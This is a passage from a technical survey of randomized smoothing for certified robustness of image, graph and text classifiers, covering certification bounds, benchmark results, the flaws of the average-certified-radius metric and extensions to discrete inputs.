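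The table shows what the algorithm returns with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples.

| Hits | Lower bound on the probability | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.499 | none, abstains |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.15 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

At 99,000 hits, the raw estimate of 0.99 would have given a radius of 1.16, so allowing for sampling error reduces it only slightly. The allowance matters much more when every copy is a hit. The true probability might then be exactly 1, which would make the radius infinite, but no finite sample can prove that. The chance of n hits in a row is pⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.001 gives a lower bound of 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 samples that is 0.99993, so no input can have a certified radius above about 3.8σ.

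More samples raise this cap slowly, from about 1.5σ for 100 samples to 3.2σ for 10,000 and 4.3σ for a million. Increasing σ raises the cap in proportion, but noisier copies are harder to classify, so the vote shares fall.

Sampling takes up most of the certification time. On 2019 hardware, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. In their survey of the field, *Trust, But Verify*, Kumari, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) therefore question the common description of smoothing as scalable. The method works with large models, but it multiplies the computation needed to run them.

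Fewer samples are needed when the question is only whether an input is robust at one chosen radius. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the program checks them, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. With σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.25 requires a lower bound of only 0.69 on the probability of a hit. Even a fixed sample of 100 copies would be enough if 90 of them were hits. The paper also gives a version of the Clopper–Pearson interval that is strictly better than the original.

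### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base model may still change its answer after a tiny attack on the clean image, so anyone who certifies the smoothed classifier but then runs the base model once per image to save time has no guarantee.

A deployed smoothed classifier is also an approximation, because it has to sample. Cohen and colleagues give a separate, faster procedure for everyday predictions. It draws perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input and returns the most common class only if a statistical test shows a clear lead over the second. Otherwise it abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, the procedure took 0.15 seconds per image, gave the correct class for 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it was correct on 69% and abstained on 1%.

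An attacker who stays within the certified radius can still make the system abstain, though it will rarely give a wrong class. Near the edge of that radius, the top class may have barely more than half of the votes, and 100 copies are too few to establish such a small lead. If abstentions are also harmful, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead.

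The 99.9% confidence refers to the random noise drawn during certification, not to the attacker's chances. If the lower bound holds, every attack within the radius fails. In the rare run where it doesn't, the stated radius may be too large, and an attacker might find a change that works every time.

Making such runs rarer reduces the radius only slightly. For 99,000 hits and σ = 0.5, lowering the permitted error from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces it by less than 1%.

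### The original ImageNet result

The base model must classify noisy images well, but ordinary training doesn't include them. Lecuyer and colleagues report that certified accuracy was close to zero when they left the noise out of training. Cohen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on images with fresh Gaussian noise added, using the same σ as for certification. In a test of different training noise levels, too little noise hurt performance more than too much.

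The table shows their certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet validation images, in percent. The column for radius 0 is the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The main result in 2019 was a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, on a dataset where no other kind of certified defence had worked. A change of that length could alter one colour value by 127 steps out of 255, or a thousand values by 4 steps each. Later methods have raised the accuracy considerably.

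The sudden zeros come from the sampling cap. With σ = 0.5, the method certifies 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 but none at 2.0, because 100,000 samples allow a radius of at most 1.91. Larger noise raises the cap but lowers accuracy at small radii.

These percentages count every certificate the algorithm issued, including any false ones. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for this, which lowers the headline result from 49% to about 48%. The choice of images matters more, because with only 500 of them, the figure for the full validation set could easily be four points higher or lower.

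At a radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43%, lower than on ImageNet even though CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, partly because its images have lower resolution. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so an image with twice the width and height can tolerate twice the σ and have twice the certified radius. The larger radius is partly an effect of the units, since the same visible change also has twice the l2 length at the higher resolution.

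With the same small network architecture, smoothing certified more CIFAR-10 images than a leading deterministic method of the time at all but the smallest radii. A larger base model widened the lead. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, smoothing's 37% certified accuracy from 2019 is still well above LipNeXt's 22.4%, although each smoothing certificate took 100,100 passes through the network.

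## How far noise-based certificates reach

The noise level σ is the main design choice in randomized smoothing. Increasing it raises the maximum certified radius but lowers accuracy, as the 2019 ImageNet results showed.

A one-dimensional example shows both effects. Suppose the base model returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. The input x = 0 is then at distance 1 from the boundary. With σ = 0.1, almost every noisy copy stays inside the interval, but 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.38. With σ = 0.5, about 95% of copies stay inside and the radius is about 0.83. With σ = 1, only 68% stay inside and the radius falls to about 0.46. Once σ passes 1.48, most copies land outside, and the smoothed classifier returns B even at the centre of A's region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses these vanishing regions and shows that the best achievable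 radius shrinks as dimension grows.

### Training on noisy and attacked inputs

A base model that handles noise better can use a higher σ while losing less accuracy. SmoothAdv, which Hadi Salman and co-authors introduced in 2019, combines training on noisy images with adversarial training. It averages the gradient over several noisy copies of an image, moves the image in the direction that most increases the smoothed classifier's loss, and trains the base model on noisy copies of the result. Later methods don't use an attack. For example, consistency training penalises the model when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image.

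These methods mostly help at larger radii. In the ImageNet comparison from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024), SmoothAdv with σ = 0.5 raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 28.6% to 36.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.2% to 53.6%.

### Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier

The smoothing proof holds for any base model, including one that removes the noise and then classifies the cleaned image. In 2020 Salman and co-authors trained denoisers for this purpose and placed them in front of existing classifiers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and co-authors replaced the custom denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so their training already covers a wide range of noise levels. Certification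 needs only one denoising step, at the noise level that matches σ, and changing σ requires no new training.

For ImageNet, Carlini and co-authors combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. At σ = 0.5, this pipeline has 74.4% ordinary accuracy. It certifies 64.4% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 52.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 46% and 37% for the noise-trained ResNet-50 at the same σ. Part of the gain comes from the larger classifier, which classifies 88.6% of clean validation images correctly.

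The next table compares the three approaches on CIFAR-10, in percent. The denoiser figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which used 10,000 samples per image and an off-the-shelf classifier. The figures in the other rows are based on 100,000 samples and smaller networks.

| Base model | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.25 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
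| Noise training | 0.5 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Noise training | 1.0 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 73.4 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 0 |
| SmoothAdv | 1.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 | 30.5 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoiser | 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

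The denoiser has the best ordinary accuracy at the two lower noise levels, but SmoothAdv certifies far more images at large radii. With the denoiser, σ = 0.5 certifies more images than σ = 1 at every radius in the table that σ = 0.5 can reach. The higher noise level helps only at radii beyond about 1.6, where 10,000 samples are too few to certify any image at σ = 0.5.

### Choosing the noise for each input

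The best σ varies from image to image. Some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and could have a large certified radius, while others are classified correctly only under light noise. A program could choose σ for each image, but the original proof would no longer hold.

That proof compares two clouds of noisy copies that have the same shape but different centres. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who moves the input may also change the width of the cloud. In high dimensions, even a small change in width matters. For an input with d coordinates, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Raising σ to 0.52 increases the length to about 28.8, roughly three standard deviations away. The two clouds then lie in thin shells that barely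 overlap, and a worst-case base model could assign a different class to each shell. Peter Súkeník and co-authors showed that proofs of this kind therefore allow σ to vary only slightly.

Some earlier methods divided the input space into regions with a constant σ, but they created and stored the regions during testing, so an answer could depend on which inputs had come before. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* certifies the choice of σ instead. The system has two parts:

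1. A noise selector, itself a smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level, picks σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its certificate gives a radius R₁ within which the choice cannot change.
2. A second smoothed classifier uses the chosen σ to label the image. Its certificate gives a radius R₂ within which the label cannot change at that σ.

The final radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂. Within R₁, every input gets the same σ, so the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier, and the ordinary certificate, which has radius R₂, applies there. If R₁ = 0.9 and R₂ = 1.2, the certified radius is 0.9. Each certificate fails with probability at most 0.0005, so the chance that either fails is at most 0.001. Sun and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

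To train the selector, the program estimates each training image's certified radius at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies. The selector learns from graded targets because some wrong choices reduce the radius more than others. If an image's radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, a wrong choice reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it reduces the radius by only 0.1.

The table compares the certified accuracy (in percent) of the dual system, the denoiser at two fixed noise levels, and Multiscale, an earlier method that tries noise levels in turn and keeps the largest one that gives a certificate.

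| Dataset and radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1 | Multiscale | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 73.5 | 48.0 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 49.5 | 32.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.75 | 38.2 | 25.2 | 28.5 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.0 | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 0 | 74.4 | 56.0 | 75.0 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 60.6 |
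| ImageNet, 1.0 | 52.4 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet, 1.5 | 34.8 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 0 | 24.0 | 25.2 | 17.0 |

The dual system certifies 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% more CIFAR-10 images than Multiscale at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On ImageNet, it certifies 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% more at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but Multiscale certifies considerably more at a radius of 2.

At every radius in the table up to 1.5, fixing σ at 0.5 certifies more images than the dual system does, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the dual system's classifier but not the fixed-noise one. The dual system's advantage is that one model gives certificates at both small and large radii. The dual system takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

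### Why the average certified radius misleads

Since accuracy at one radius trades off against accuracy at another, many researchers have summarised a model by its average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues examined ten papers from leading conferences that customised the model and claimed the best results, and found that seven based the claim on ACR alone.

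A 2024 critique proves that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily high average certified radius (ACR). If a classifier returns the same class for every input, its true radius is infinite on every image of that class. Only the number of samples limits the radius it can certify, which grows without bound as that number increases.

Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes and the noise level is σ = 1. One classifier always returns the first class. The other is correct on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version classifies every image correctly.

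| Samples per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, useful classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.90 | 1.26 |

The ranking flips twice as the number of samples grows, and beyond 200 the constant classifier always wins.

This happens because the radius rises very steeply as the vote share approaches 1. Raising an image's share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising another's from 0 to 0.76. Small gains on easy images can therefore increase ACR as much as large gains on hard ones. Sun and colleagues found the same bias toward easy images in the training methods. They measured how strongly each image affects the weights during training. Easy images had 0.45 times the influence of hard ones under plain noise training, but 4.28 times under CAT-RS, the leading method by ACR.

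To test the explanation, they built a training method that openly exploits it. Partway through training, the method discards the hard images, samples the easiest remaining ones more often, and searches for noise that still makes the model misclassify them. This gave the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels. With σ = 1, ACR rose from 0.534 under plain noise training to 0.844, while ordinary accuracy fell from 51.5% to 42.0%. A face recognition system trained this way could have an excellent ACR without ever learning to recognise certain people.

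Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements:

- When the number of samples and the confidence level are fixed, report certified accuracy at each radius, using the best σ for that radius. This suits a user who decides on a radius first and then builds a model for it.
- When they may vary, report the whole distribution of vote shares for the correct class, measured with about 100,000 samples. One model is better than another in every setting if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, more of its images have a share above that threshold.

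The earlier training methods certify more images at large radii, as the SmoothAdv results show, but they certify fewer at small radii, which the average certified radius (ACR) does not reveal.

### The dimension barrier for l-infinity attacks

All the radii above are l2 distances. As with Lipschitz networks, covering l-infinity attacks means dividing the radius by √d, which is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An l2 radius of 1 therefore covers l-infinity changes of up to 0.0026, or about two thirds of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Covering the common budget of 8/255 would take an l2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, that requires a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range of a colour value.

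Three papers in 2020 examined whether a different kind of noise could do better. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution. The proof uses a base model that compares the sum of the coordinates with a threshold. An attacker who raises all d coordinates by ε shifts the sum by εd. The noise in different coordinates largely cancels, so it spreads the sum by only about σ√d. The shift therefore matches the spread once ε reaches about σ/√d, whatever the shape of the distribution.

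In a rough calculation with σ = 0.5, 99% of votes for the top class and 1% for the next, Gaussian noise certifies an l-infinity radius of about 0.76 steps out of 255 on a 224-by-224 image. Their bound limits any other noise of this type and strength to about 2.3 steps.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) removes the assumption that the noise is independent. It proves that if a noise distribution guarantees a fixed l-infinity radius for every base model, its variance must grow in proportion to d on at least 99% of the coordinates. Smoothing therefore cannot certify a much larger l-infinity radius than the one obtained by dividing the l2 radius by √d.

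*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves the broadest limit. For any noise distribution, even one that varies arbitrarily with the input, smoothing can have useful certified accuracy only at l-infinity radii on the order of 1/√d or smaller, where d is the input dimension. The proof assumes that the certificate uses only the label probabilities under noise, so a method that used more information about the base model might certify larger radii.

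The choice of noise matters more for l1 attacks. Yang and colleagues found that uniform noise, which fills a cube around the input, certified 55% of ImageNet images at an l1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 4. The previous best method, which used Laplace noise, certified 48% and 14%.

Some later methods reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) first projects the image onto the directions in which real images vary most, so changes in the remaining directions have no effect. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and derives an l2 certificate for the full image.

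### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Adding noise can produce copies of an input that could not occur in practice, or on which the base model has low confidence. Some systems discard these copies and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can certify too large a radius when it is applied to these vote shares.

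Suppose a filter discards nine in ten noisy copies, and the classifier labels 90% of the rest as class A. Then 9% of all the copies are kept and labelled A. The smoothing proof limits how fast that 9% can change as the input changes. It does not limit how fast the 90% can change, because the share of copies that pass the filter also depends on the input.

In a one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which the base model labels 0, and above 1, which it labels 1. At x = −0.1, 57.6% of the kept copies are labeled 0, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because by symmetry the majority label changes at x = 0, only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives shares of 18.4% for label 0 and 13.6% for label 1, and the two-sided formula then gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

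The usual formula remains valid if the kept region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A range of valid colour values is convex, but the regions kept by confidence filters generally aren't. For non-convex regions, counting all copies always gives a valid certificate. If the spread of the kept noise provably never exceeds a known limit, Khilji and colleagues can also certify directly from the filtered votes, using a different formula that often gives a larger radius.

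AuditVotes, a published defence, keeps a noisy copy only if the base model's confidence is above 0.9. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the usual formula gave a certified accuracy of 60.07%, but the valid calculation gave 32.02%. Smoothing without any filter certified 39.17%, so the filter reduced the number of valid certificates. A search on 128 selected images confirmed 12 label changes inside the radii that the faulty formula had given.

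### Certified and observed robustness

Even when the calculation is right, smoothed classifiers usually withstand larger attacks than their certificates cover. The proof has to allow for a base model that jumps from one class to another across a flat boundary, while a real network's scores change more gradually. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a larger radius for a base model whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant. The improvement is greatest when the vote is close. Training with noise increases it by making networks smoother. In a ResNet-110, the steepest slope that a search found near the inputs fell from 235 without noise in training to 19 with σ = 0.5.

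On CIFAR-10, the adjusted radii came much closer to the accuracy observed under attack, but they are not certificates, because the search for the steepest slope can miss it, which would make the radius too large. The attack also did not target the smoothed classifier directly, so the observed accuracy is probably somewhat too high. Both errors make it hard to tell how much of the gap smoothness explains.

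The same work contains an improvement that does give valid certificates. The two-sided formula needs an upper limit on the vote share of every rival class. With 1,000 classes and a total error of 0.001, the standard correction allows each limit an error of only one in a million, which makes the limits loose. Delattre and co-authors use a first batch of samples to merge the unlikely classes into one group, leaving three to five groups in most cases. A limit on a group's total share also applies to every class in it, so fewer limits are needed, and each can be tighter because its permitted error is larger.

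### The cost of sampling and ways to reduce it

The diffusion pipeline used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, a tenth of the number used in 2019, but each copy went through 857 million parameters. That is a lot of computation for a system that has to answer quickly.

One shortcut is to train a second network to predict the radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) does this, but it overestimated the radius for about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images, by roughly 30% on average, so its predictions cannot serve as certificates. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the model's class probabilities, which have far fewer dimensions than the image. They report that the method keeps the formal guarantee, needs no noise training, and reduces the computation per image almost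 tenfold. On two small devices, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi 4, it was up to 494 times faster.

The proxy certificates of Zargarbashi and colleagues accept a limited rate of false certificates in exchange for speed. The proxy is a simple test. It adds noise to the input once, runs the model, and approves the prediction if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. A few hundred unlabelled images set the threshold in advance:

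1. Run the full smoothing certificate on each calibration image. Only the images that fail it can lead to false approvals.
2. Add noise to each image and find how often the proxy would approve one that failed.
3. Choose the lowest threshold that keeps this rate below a target.

The target error rate has to be lower than the rate promised to the user, because an attacker can push inputs towards approval, though the smoothing theorem limits how far. For a promised rate of 5%, σ = 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, the target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.14/0.5), or about 2.7%. It falls to 0.4% at a radius of 0.5 and to 0.08% at 0.75, and 500 calibration images are too few to establish a rate of 0.08%.

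The table shows the certified accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the proxy, "certified" means only that the prediction was correct and the proxy accepted it.

| Radius | Full smoothing, 2,000 model calls | Proxy, 51 model calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.08 | 48.53 |
| 0.25 | 53.61 | 41.70 |
| 0.50 | 47.62 | 28.04 |
| 0.75 | 41.12 | none |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 calls to choose the label by majority vote and the remaining call to determine whether to approve it. One variant uses a single noisy copy for both steps, which takes fewer calls but makes the label random. Another runs the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve the label. It approves slightly more images than full smoothing does but still takes 829 calls on average at a radius of 0.14.

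The ordinary smoothing procedure's error rate of one in a thousand applies to each input separately, whereas the proxy's guarantee is marginal, so it holds only on average over inputs. If clean inputs are drawn at random from the same source as the calibration images, and an attacker then changes each one within the budget, the proxy will approve a changed prediction for at most 5% of them on average.

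This is weaker in several ways:

- It promises nothing about any particular input. The proxy could approve one vulnerable image almost every time, and false approvals could be far more common in a rare class.
- The 5% is a share of all inputs. At a radius of 0.14 the proxy approves 56% of images, so the guarantee allows up to 9% of its approvals to be false. At 0.5 it approves 29%, and the figure rises to 17%.
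- The average also runs over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can exceed the limit. In one test with a vision transformer, the observed rate was 5.79%.
- The attacker may alter the inputs but must not choose which clean images arrive. Someone who submits only images of a kind that the proxy handles badly is outside the threat model, and so is an ordinary change in the kind of images the system receives.

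On average, the ordinary procedure allows about ten false certificates per 10,000 inputs, and the proxy allows about 500. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the proxy for uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs should get the full certificate. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, lower than the proxy's 48.53%, but it takes one pass per image and its guarantee holds for every input.

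## Certificates for text, graphs and mixed inputs

Gaussian noise suits inputs that can change by small amounts. Words can't change this way, because adding 0.3 to a word's number in a dictionary gives either no word or an unrelated one. An edge in a graph, such as a link between two accounts, is either present or absent. Pixels can change by small amounts, but an attacker may be able to replace a few of them entirely. Turning one pixel of a colour image from black to white is a change of l2 length √3, or about 1.7, which is more than most of the radii that Gaussian smoothing certifies.

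The natural budget in these cases is l0, the number of parts that change. Smoothing can still provide a certificate if the noise deletes, masks or flips whole parts at random.

### Keeping a few parts at random

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) derives a certificate from random masking. The classifier keeps k of the input's d parts, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with a marker for "missing". A base model classifies the masked input, and the class it predicts most often over many random choices becomes the final prediction.

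Suppose an attacker changes r parts. If the random choice keeps none of them, the base model sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack, so its answer cannot change. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k parts from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid the changed parts. The kept parts therefore miss every change with probability

C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

The attack can change only the remaining votes, a share Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k). A top class with a vote share above ½ + Δ therefore keeps its majority.

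With d = 100, k = 10 and r = 2, the probability is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or about 0.81. The attacker can alter at most 19% of the votes, so the top class needs more than 69%.

| Parts changed | Chance that the kept parts miss every change | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | above 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.81 | above 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.65 | above 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.52 | above 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.47 | impossible |

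Limiting the other classes' vote shares helps here too, because a lead of more than 2Δ over every other class is enough for a certificate. With two changed parts, 60% of the votes against 10% for the next class therefore also gives a certificate. Halving k to 5 doubles the largest possible budget from 6 parts to 12, but the base model then has to classify the input from a twentieth of its contents.

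On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's median certificate covered 16 replaced pixels, while that of a method from about the same time that replaced pixels with random values covered 1. On MNIST digits, the medians were 8 and 4. A likely reason is that a base model can tell which pixels are missing but not which ones have random values.

### The worst case as a knapsack

Masking is easy to analyse because each noisy copy either includes a changed part of the input or hides them all. With other discrete noise, the original and attacked inputs can produce the same copies with different probabilities, so the proof needs the ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, as in Gaussian smoothing.

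*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the calculation as a fractional knapsack problem. Each possible noisy copy is an item whose weight is its probability under the original input and whose value is its probability under the attacked input. The worst base model assigns the top class to items with a total weight of p_A, the class's vote share, and the lowest possible total value. These are the items with the lowest value per unit of weight, including a fraction of the last one if necessary. Their total value is the smallest vote share that the class could have after the attack.

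Listing every possible text or graph would take too long, but many copies have exactly the same ratio of cost to weight. The program can treat all copies with the same ratio as one item, which often leaves only a handful of items to consider.

### Noise for sparse graphs

A graph neural network classifies a node, such as an account or a scientific paper, from its own features and those of its neighbours. The obvious way to add noise is to flip each possible edge with the same small probability, but this mostly adds false edges, because most real graphs have far more missing edges than present ones. In Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers with about six edges each, a flip probability of 0.01 adds around 28 false edges per paper, far more than it has real ones.

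*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) uses noise that adds each absent edge with probability p₊ and deletes each present edge with probability p₋. Because the two rates are separate, the noise can delete many edges while adding very few. The knapsack problem stays small because only the positions that the attacker changed affect the likelihood ratio. Grouping outcomes by how many of those positions the noise flips gives r + 1 groups for r changes, whatever the size of the graph. In earlier methods, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

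With p₊ = 0.01 and p₋ = 0.6, an attacker who adds one edge could reduce the top class's share of a node's votes from 90% to 55%. The edge is missing from 99% of noisy copies before the attack and from 60% after it. In the worst case, all the votes for the top class come from copies without the edge, so its share falls to 0.9 × 0.60/0.99, or 55%. A second addition could reduce it to 33%. The same node can withstand three deletions, because the base model already classifies copies that have lost most of their edges.

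The table shows the average number of changes certified per node on Cora-ML when the attacker edits the nodes' features, which are also sparse yes-or-no entries.

| Noise | Deletions | Additions |
|---|---|---|
| Flip every entry with probability 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Keep a random 20% of entries | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.6 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| p₊ = 0.01, p₋ = 0.8 | 12.65 | 4.94 |

These figures use a million noisy copies. Changes to edges are harder to certify than changes to features, and added edges are the hardest, since a few links to papers on another subject can outnumber a node's real ones. Attackers usually find it easier to add edges than to remove them. A certificate against deletions is still useful if an attacker has already added edges to the graph we observe. If they added up to r edges, deleting those edges would recover the clean graph, so a certificate for up to r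 deletions covers it.

### Cleaning the noisy graph

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditVotes*, put a denoiser in front of the graph network. The certificate remains valid, as it did for images. The denoiser compares the features of each pair of nodes, removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between similar ones. The table gives certified accuracy in percent against 20 changed edges, computed with 10,000 noisy graphs.

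| Dataset | 20 deletions, no denoiser | 20 deletions, denoiser | 20 additions, no denoiser | 20 additions, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 51.7 | 60.8 | 14.7 | 70.9 |
| Cora-ML | 48.8 | 61.4 | 14.0 | 71.2 |
| PubMed | 58.7 | 66.2 | out of memory | 80.0 |

Lai and colleagues report gains of around 400% against edge additions, but the baseline's accuracy had fallen to 14 or 15%, about what guessing would give with six or seven classes. The noise rate they used, p₊ = 0.2, adds over 400 random edges to each Citeseer node.

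With the denoiser, certified accuracy on Citeseer and PubMed at 20 edge additions is the same as accuracy with no attack. The denoiser rebuilds the graph from node features, which the attacker cannot change under this threat model, so the classifier probably makes little use of the original edges. A model that did not use the edges would be certified against any number of edge changes. Relying on features may be a sensible defence where they are trustworthy and informative, but it would fail against an attacker who can edit both features and edges.

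The full system also discards noisy copies of the graph on which the base model has low confidence. Khilji and colleagues showed that this filtering invalidated the system's image certificates, and the graph theorem has the same fault. Suppose p₊ = 0.2, p₋ = 0.6 and an attacker adds three edges. Before the attack, the filter keeps two groups of copies. The first consists of some of the copies with none of the three edges. It makes up 7.2% of all copies and gets label A. The second consists of all the copies with all three edges. It makes up 0.8% and gets label B. Label A has 90% of the kept votes, so the theorem certifies it. After the attack, the first group shrinks to 3.0% of all copies and the second grows to 6.4%, so B wins. The table above therefore omits the filtered results.

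Certification on Cora-ML takes about nine minutes with or without the denoiser, and each noisy graph yields a vote for every node at once. Lai and colleagues also test on nodes that were absent during training. Many earlier experiments tested only on nodes that were present, where a model that has memorised the clean graph can look perfectly robust.

### Splitting the graph, and injected nodes

GNNCert assigns each edge to one of T groups by hashing the names of its two nodes, runs the base model on each group separately, and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting an edge affects one group, so r changes can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2r votes. The certificate is deterministic, requires no random sampling, and needs only T model calls. On Cora-ML with 20 groups, 65.1% of nodes are correctly classified and certified against 7 changed edges, or 74.2% with the denoiser of Lai and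 colleagues. A successor, AGNNCert, uses 100 groups on a product graph with 2.4 million nodes and 62 million edges. It achieves 84.2% accuracy without an attack and 83.4% certified accuracy at 20 changed edges.

An edge budget works poorly if the attacker can create new accounts, because a single fake node can add any number of edges. One remedy is noise that deletes whole nodes as well as edges. If it deletes each node, and then each remaining edge, with probability 0.9, a fake node with five edges has no influence in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 96%, of the copies. For m such nodes, the masking argument applies with 0.96ᵐ. The guarantee still requires a limit on the number of edges per fake node.

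*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) removes that limit by splitting the graph by node. Everything one node contributes goes into the same group, so a fake node can change only one vote however many edges it has. In tests with five edges per injected node, this version certified more nodes than every method it was compared with, including node-deleting noise. Splitting by edge did worse than the best version of node-deleting noise, as expected when each fake node can spoil five groups.

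### Word substitutions

In one common threat model for text classifiers, the attacker can replace words with synonyms from a fixed list. Mao Ye and co-authors published a smoothing certificate for this case in 2020. The noise replaces every word with a random choice from that word's list. Swapping a word for a synonym changes which list the noise draws from, but the two lists largely overlap. If they share 95% of their entries and the attacker swaps four words, there is a 0.95⁴, or 81%, chance that the noisy text is one the original could also have produced. The top class then needs about 69% of the votes, nearly the same as in the masking example. As with other smoothing methods, estimating that share usually takes thousands of model calls.

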